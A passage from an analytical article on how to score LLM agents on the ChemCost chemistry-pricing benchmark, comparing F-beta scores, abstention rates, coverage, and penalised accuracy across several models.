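With *β* = 1, this is the ordinary F1. F2 gives more weight to recall, and F0.5 gives more weight to precision. Whether tools made Qwen3.5-Plus's lists better or worse depends on the choice of *β*.

| Qwen3.5-Plus | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
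| Step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 84.3 | 86.6 | 89.1 |
| With tools | 85.6 | 70.4 | 59.8 |

The opposite happened in a test of retrieval from papers. When Vepreva and colleagues converted articles on metal complexes to text, GPT-5's precision fell and its recall rose. Its F2 score, which gives more weight to recall, rose from 0.20 to 0.37, while its F0.5 score, which gives more weight to precision, fell slightly from 0.35 to 0.33.

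Even F1 doesn't weight recall and precision equally in every run. Christen and colleagues show that it equals an ordinary weighted average of the two, in which the weight on recall is precision / (precision + recall). For Qwen, that weight is 48 per cent without tools and 65 per cent with them, so the F1 scores for the two runs are based on different weightings.

The result also depends on whether F1 is calculated before or after averaging. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out that researchers use the same name for the average of several F1 scores and for the F1 of averaged precision and recall. Suppose a model has precision 1.0 and recall 0.2 on one reaction, and the reverse on another. Its F1 is 0.33 on both, so its average F1 is also 0.33. But its average precision and recall are both 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6. The published ChemCost figures don't include F1,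 and an F1 calculated from them may differ from the average F1 over individual reactions.

With that caution, these are the scores for the ingredient lists on clean input, next to the share of costs within 25 per cent of the right answer:

| Agent | F0.5 | F1 | F2 | Costs within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 85.6 | 70.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 46.9 | 41.5 | 49.4 |
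| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 53.2 | 34.6 |
| ChemLLM-20B | 78.8 | 67.3 | 58.7 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 scores 10 points higher than Claude on F0.5 but 15 points lower on F2. The more serious problem is that ChemLLM comes second on all three combined scores, though it never worked out the price of a reaction. DeepSeek, which is almost level with Qwen on cost, comes last or next to last. No choice of *β* fixes this, because the lists are a poor guide to whether an agent can do the task.

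### Comparing agents that answer different numbers of questions

Cost accuracy is also hard to compare with one number when agents abstain at different rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give an extreme example. One model answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while another answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05 per cent of all questions, compared with 8 per cent for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5 per cent, compared with 72 per cent. Neither comparison shows which model is better at judging when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99 per cent accuracy if it gave only its most confident answers.

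Researchers plot a coverage curve to compare models at the same coverage. They sort each model's answers by confidence and calculate the error rate for the most confident 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on. Suppose model X answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right, while model Y answers 80 and gets 60 right. X looks more reliable, with 90 per cent of its answers correct against 75 per cent for Y. But if 38 of Y's 40 most confident answers are right, Y is ahead at the same coverage, with 95 per cent correct.

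Zhang and colleagues used this approach to examine TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain. When the trained models abstained, the original models would have answered wrongly 84.3 per cent of the time on average. A filter that withheld the original models' least certain answers did about as well, at 84.6 per cent. The trained models still made fewer errors at the same coverage, but mainly because training had improved the answers themselves.

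Precision-recall curves require a confidence score for each answer, which ChemCost's agents don't give. They also help only if confidence tracks accuracy, which it didn't do consistently for most of the models ChemBench tested.

A simpler step is to report the share of questions answered (coverage), the share of answers that are right (precision) and overall accuracy side by side. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) does this for a system that finds evidence in biology papers. On questions about biological databases, the system raised GPT-4o's precision from 42.8 to 53.8 per cent, but GPT-4o answered fewer questions (32.9 per cent instead of 46.7), so its overall accuracy fell from 20.0 to 17.7 per cent. Over four sets of questions, GPT-5.4's precision stayed at 58.3 per cent, but it answered more questions with the system, so its overall accuracy rose from 50.5 to 54.6 per cent. As in ChemCost, the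 samples differ, because the runs without the system used the full benchmark and those with it used about 80 per cent of the questions.

These are the same kind of estimates for ChemCost, in per cent. A cost counts as right if it is within 25 per cent of the correct value. The last column is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

| Agent | Answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all | Right minus wrong |
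|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 72.7 | 70 | 50.6 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 53 | 49.4 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 45.5 | 84 | 38.3 | 31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.5 | 57 | 37.0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1 | 49 | 34.6 | −2 |

GPT-5 ranks third when abstentions count as failures and first when they are excluded. These rankings depend on the abstention rates and accuracy scores covering the same reactions. If the rates cover 121 reactions and the scores only 81, GPT-5's accuracy on the reactions it answered could be as low as 56 per cent and Qwen's as high as 85, which would put Qwen ahead.

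GPT-5 may also have answered only the easier reactions. Scoring two agents on the reactions that both answered would help test this. If DeepSeek got its usual 53 per cent right on those, GPT-5 would be far ahead, but if DeepSeek also scored much higher on them, GPT-5 might have no lead. Comparing all five agents this way would leave few reactions to score. If the agents had abstained independently, all five would have answered about 17 of the 121 reactions with clean input, and only one with an altered format. They probably abstained on many of the same reactions, so the number would be higher, but with an altered format it could not exceed the 30 that GPT-5 answered.

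The jointly answered reactions are also an unusual sample, because the most cautious agent largely determines which ones remain. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls scoring models on items chosen with the same models' outputs a form of circular analysis. It cites a case in which two families of models were nearly tied, but either could lead by six to eleven points depending on which questions were chosen.

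Counting abstentions as failures, as ChemCost does, avoids these selection problems and measures how often a chemist gets a usable cost, but it penalises a wild guess no more than an abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as in the last column of the table. On its 6,000 factual questions, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the penalised score with 36 per cent accuracy, because it made fewer wrong guesses. The penalised score can favour a model that never answers, a flaw Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Such a model would score zero, which would place it fourth among the 36 models they tested and above Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the ChemCost table.

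The choice between these scores matters less when abstentions are rare. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models abstained on about 2 per cent of the questions in a test of invented facts, and the ranking was nearly the same whether abstentions earned credit or were left out. ChemCost's abstention rates of 7 to 55 per cent are far too high for the choice to matter so little. Abstention rates also depend partly on the prompt. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that adding a "none" option to questions whose right answers had been removed made every model less likely to give a false answer, but ten of eleven models also abstained more often when they shouldn't have. ChemCost's instructions offer a similar option by telling agents what to return if they can't finish.

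How heavily to penalise a wrong cost depends on what the chemist will do with it. By the estimates above, Qwen gave a wrong cost for 22 of every 100 reactions and GPT-5 for 7, but Qwen gave a right cost for 12 more than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice if a wrong cost does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. A chemist who will check every price before ordering can set the penalty well below 0.8 and choose Qwen. Ordering straight from the agent's list calls for a higher penalty, which favours GPT-5 if the abstention rates hold for the reactions in question.
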